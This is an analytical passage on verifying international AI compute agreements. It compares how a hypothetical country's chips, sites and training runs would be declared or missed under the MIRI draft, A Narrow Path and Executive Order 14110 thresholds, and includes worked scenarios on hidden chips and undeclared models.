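With light notification, owners of clusters between, say, a tenth of the threshold and the full threshold would report each cluster's location, owner and rough size. Inspectors could then compare these reports with sales records. This remedy reveals the most because it covers every site in that range, whether or not anyone suspects it. Companies may accept this more easily than armed forces, for whom even a cluster's location can be secret.

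Random checks accuse nobody and expose no intelligence source. They also deter violations that inspectors never find. In the simple model in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a violator goes ahead only if

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

A 50 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter a violation if the gain equals the penalty, but the chance has to be 90 per cent if a powerful model is worth nine times the penalty. Nearly all the inspectors' visits, however, disturb people who have done nothing wrong. Inspectors can leave out private homes, because 16 chips would use far more electricity than a household does.

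Any of these remedies will reveal something, so the parties have to decide what inspectors may learn. Baker and colleagues want checks that protect models, data and code from theft. A chip count or a meter reading protects these fairly well, but an explanation of what the chips are doing may not. For sensitive facilities, the MIRI draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different rules for different sites could weaken support for the agreement if states see the differences as unfair.

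A high threshold makes it easier for a state to protect its secrets. Suppose a military base draws 5 MW for radar, workshops and offices. Even if all that power went to H100s and their cooling, the base could run only about 3,000 of them. If the threshold is 10,000, a meter outside the fence is enough to show that the base isn't running a cluster that large. A meter can't show this if the threshold is 16, because 16 chips would account for only half a per cent of the load. The other parties would have to accept the commander's word or send someone inside.

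## One country's declaration under three sets of rules

The same country could submit very different declarations depending on where an agreement draws its lines. Take an invented country with 67,840 AI chips, all of them H100s:

- a data centre with 60,000
- a cloud company's site with 5,000, which customers rent
- a university cluster with 400
- a bank's server room with 40
- 300 offices, each with a separate eight-chip server, for a total of 2,400

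The country's developers plan three training runs in the agreement's first year. The data centre's owner will train a new model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A customer of the cloud company will fine-tune that model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the university will train a small model from scratch with 5 × 10^21 FLOP. If each run used its whole site at 40 per cent of the rated 16-bit speed, the runs would take about 15 days, 28 hours and nine hours respectively. The estimates below use the same speed and utilisation.

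### The rules

The first set of rules, the MIRI draft agreement, sets a cluster threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. It requires states to report training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

The second set of rules comes from *A Narrow Path*, Miotti and colleagues' 2025 plan for preventing superintelligence for at least 20 years. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief by ControlAI, the group behind the plan, describes the plan's licences. A developer needs one to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a cloud provider or data centre needs one to operate above 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 101 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten list the plan's prohibition thresholds as 10^27 FLOP for a run and 10^19 FLOP/s for computing speed, or about 10,100 H100s. Their list doesn't specify whether the speed limit applies to a whole site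 or only to the chips working on one job, so the comparison assumes a whole site. It also assumes that each government declares to the other parties whatever it licenses, because national regulators issue the licences in the brief.

The third set of rules is a hypothetical treaty that nobody has proposed, invented for this comparison. It would ban nothing and would use Executive Order 14110's reporting thresholds of 10^26 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP/s for a single data centre.

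### What the country declares

In the table, "invisible" means that nothing in the declaration would reveal the item.

| Item | MIRI draft | *A Narrow Path* | Executive order's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre, 60,000 chips | Declared | Banned at this size | Invisible |
| Cloud site, 5,000 | Declared | Declared | Invisible |
| University cluster, 400 | Declared | Declared | Invisible |
| Bank server room, 40 | Declared | Invisible | Invisible |
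| 300 offices, 8 each | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |
| New model, 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Banned | Declared | Invisible |
| Fine-tune, 2 × 10^23 FLOP | Banned | Declared if it adds significant capabilities | Invisible |
| Small model, 5 × 10^21 FLOP | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |

Under the executive order's thresholds, the country would submit an empty declaration if it counted 16-bit operations, because its data centre's 16-bit speed is 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 59 per cent of the threshold. The order doesn't specify a bit length, however, and at 8 bits the same chips perform 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, so the country would have to declare 88 per cent of its chips. At either bit length, the data centre could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 49 days or less. The country would have to declare any run above that total, but if it counted in 16 bits and hid the run, the other parties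 would have no record of the site.

The MIRI draft would allow the data centre, under monitoring, but ban the run planned for it. *A Narrow Path* would license the run but not a data centre of that size. The owner could comply with the size limit by dividing the chips among six sites of 10,000, each just under the limit. On one of those sites the run would take 88 days instead of 15. Linking all six would cut it to about 15 days again. If the rules counted linked sites as one, the six would exceed the limit, but ControlAI's brief has no such provision.

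The fine-tune is twice the MIRI draft's limit for post-training, so the draft would ban it. Its developer might avoid the ban by splitting the work into two successive runs, because the draft doesn't clearly add them together, but inspectors would still have to approve both. ControlAI would require an application licence for work of any size that builds on a licensed model, with automatic approval if the work adds no significant capabilities. But a customer who started from an older, unlicensed model would apparently not need one.

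ControlAI would also prohibit some capabilities in models below the thresholds, such as the ability to improve or develop other AI systems. The university's small model could therefore be illegal even though the country never had to declare it.

For this country, the MIRI draft's much lower cluster threshold adds only the bank's 40 chips. The draft covers 65,440 chips and *A Narrow Path* covers 65,400, counting those in the oversized data centre. The difference would be much larger in a country with hundreds of server rooms like the bank's. The bank might also have to move its chips out of its own server room, which would be a heavy burden for only 40 chips. This is because Scher and colleagues want declared chips in places that inspectors can reach within about 12 hours of an international airport, and would let the inspectorate order a country to consolidate its chips into fewer facilities.

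The draft's remaining gap is the offices, whose 2,400 chips could together perform 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days if their connections were fast enough. Networking them for one job would turn them into a covered cluster, but nobody could tell from the register that this had happened.

Two other proposals would also treat the country differently. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and inference at 10^20 FLOP/s, which would allow the data centre. It would also require registration above 10^25 FLOP, counting a fine-tune together with its base model. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) would ban runs above 10^25 FLOP, including the country's largest, but Koopmanschap and Barten list no cluster threshold for this proposal.

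### An unlisted 12 MW load

Suppose another state notices a building that draws 12 MW around the clock and isn't in the country's declaration. At about 1 kW per chip, the building could hold roughly 12,000 H100s.

Under the MIRI draft, the government would have to show that the building holds at most 16 H100-equivalents. Those would account for only about 0.2 per cent of the building's electrical load, so inspectors would probably have to go inside to check.

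Under *A Narrow Path*, the government would have to show that the building holds no more than 101 H100s. If the building is full of AI chips, the operator needed a licence, and the site may also exceed the prohibition threshold of 10^19 FLOP/s, depending on its cooling. If each chip and its share of the server use 1 kW, the site exceeds the threshold only if cooling adds less than about 19 per cent to that power use. With less efficient cooling, the building would hold too few chips to exceed the threshold, but it would still be an unlicensed site.

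If the treaty used the executive order's numbers, the government could decline to answer. A cluster of H100s that just reached the threshold would need about 100 MW, or half that if the treaty counted 8-bit operations.

### Nine hundred missing chips

Next, suppose manufacturers' records show that the country bought 900 H100s beyond those it declared and those in the 300 offices. The government replies that these chips are in groups too small to require declaration. The table shows how many separate sites the country would need to keep them in groups that small.

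| Rules | Largest undeclared group | Separate sites needed | Time for all 900 to reach a run threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 16 | 57 | 33 days to 10^24 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | 101 | 9 | 11 months to 10^25 FLOP |
| Executive order's numbers | About 101,000 | 1 | 9 years to 10^26 FLOP |

The third treaty could reasonably ignore 900 chips because, as the last column shows, they are too few to complete the runs it covers in any useful time. But in about a month, the same chips could complete a run that the MIRI draft bans.

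Even 57 sites would not necessarily make the chips lawful, because the draft bans splitting up clusters. The government might have to show that the buyers had kept the chips in small groups from the start. If the missing chips were H200s, the draft's memory limit would allow only nine per group, so the government would need 100 sites.

In this country, though, 57 sites may sound more plausible. Each of the 300 offices could add a second eight-chip server without exceeding 16 chips, so 113 offices could hold all the missing chips. The register doesn't include the offices, so to check this, other states would need the offices' addresses and permission to visit a sample.

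Nine sites would be much easier to arrange, but under ControlAI's wording a cloud company that used them might still need a licence. The compute licence is for "cloud service providers and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP/s". If that threshold applies to a provider's total capacity, a cloud company with 100 chips at each of nine sites would need a licence, while a manufacturer with the same chips might not. A treaty would have to specify whether the threshold applies to a provider's total capacity or to each site.

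### A model with no declared run

Finally, a company in the country releases a model that outside experts estimate took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The government has not declared any training run for that model.

This is 40 times the MIRI draft's limit. Even if the experts overestimated by a factor of ten, the run would still have been illegal, so arguing about the estimate wouldn't help the government much. The government would have to show that the company trained the model before the agreement or in another country.

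Under *A Narrow Path*, the estimate is only four times the licence threshold. If it were five times too high, the true figure would be 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the company would have needed no licence. The government might also say the model came from the licensed run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure well within the error of an outside estimate. To rule out that explanation, each declaration should name the model that the run will produce, and inspectors should be able to compare the released model with saved copies from the run.

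Under the executive order's numbers, the company had nothing to report unless the true figure was at least 2.5 times the experts' estimate.

The three observations are more informative together than separately. The 900 missing chips would need about three and a half years to train the model, but 12,000 H100s in the unlisted building could do it in 98 days. Under either of the first two sets of rules, other states could ask about the building and the model and compare the answers. Under the third, the government could truthfully reply "below the threshold" to each question, even though the country would have a large hidden data centre and a powerful model that was probably trained there.

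### If chips become twice as fast

Suppose every owner replaces its H100s with the same number of chips that are twice as fast and use the same power. The results for the three training runs would stay the same, because run thresholds are set in operations, but the data centre would finish its run in about a week. The estimate for the released model wouldn't change either.

Several results for sites would change:

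- **Executive order's numbers.** The data centre reaches 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so the country has to declare it whichever bit length the treaty uses. Everything else stays invisible.
- ***A Narrow Path*.** The data centre's owner now needs 12 sites instead of six. The cloud site is about 1 per cent below the prohibition threshold, so adding one more rack could make it illegal. The bank's 40 chips still don't need a licence.
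- **The 12 MW building.** If it is full of AI chips, it exceeds the prohibition threshold in *A Narrow Path* unless cooling adds more than about 137 per cent. It remains far below the executive order's threshold.
- **The missing chips.** If the 900 are also of the new type, hiding them lawfully takes at least 113 sites under the MIRI draft and 18 under *A Narrow Path*, but still only one with the executive order's numbers.

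Under the MIRI draft, the biggest change could come from the 300 offices. A server with eight of the new chips equals exactly 16 H100s in speed, which is still allowed. But it would exceed the draft's memory limit of 1,280 GB if each chip has more than 160 GB, which is quite likely because an H200 already has 141 GB. The country's register would then grow from four entries to 304, and every office would have to move its server into a monitored facility.
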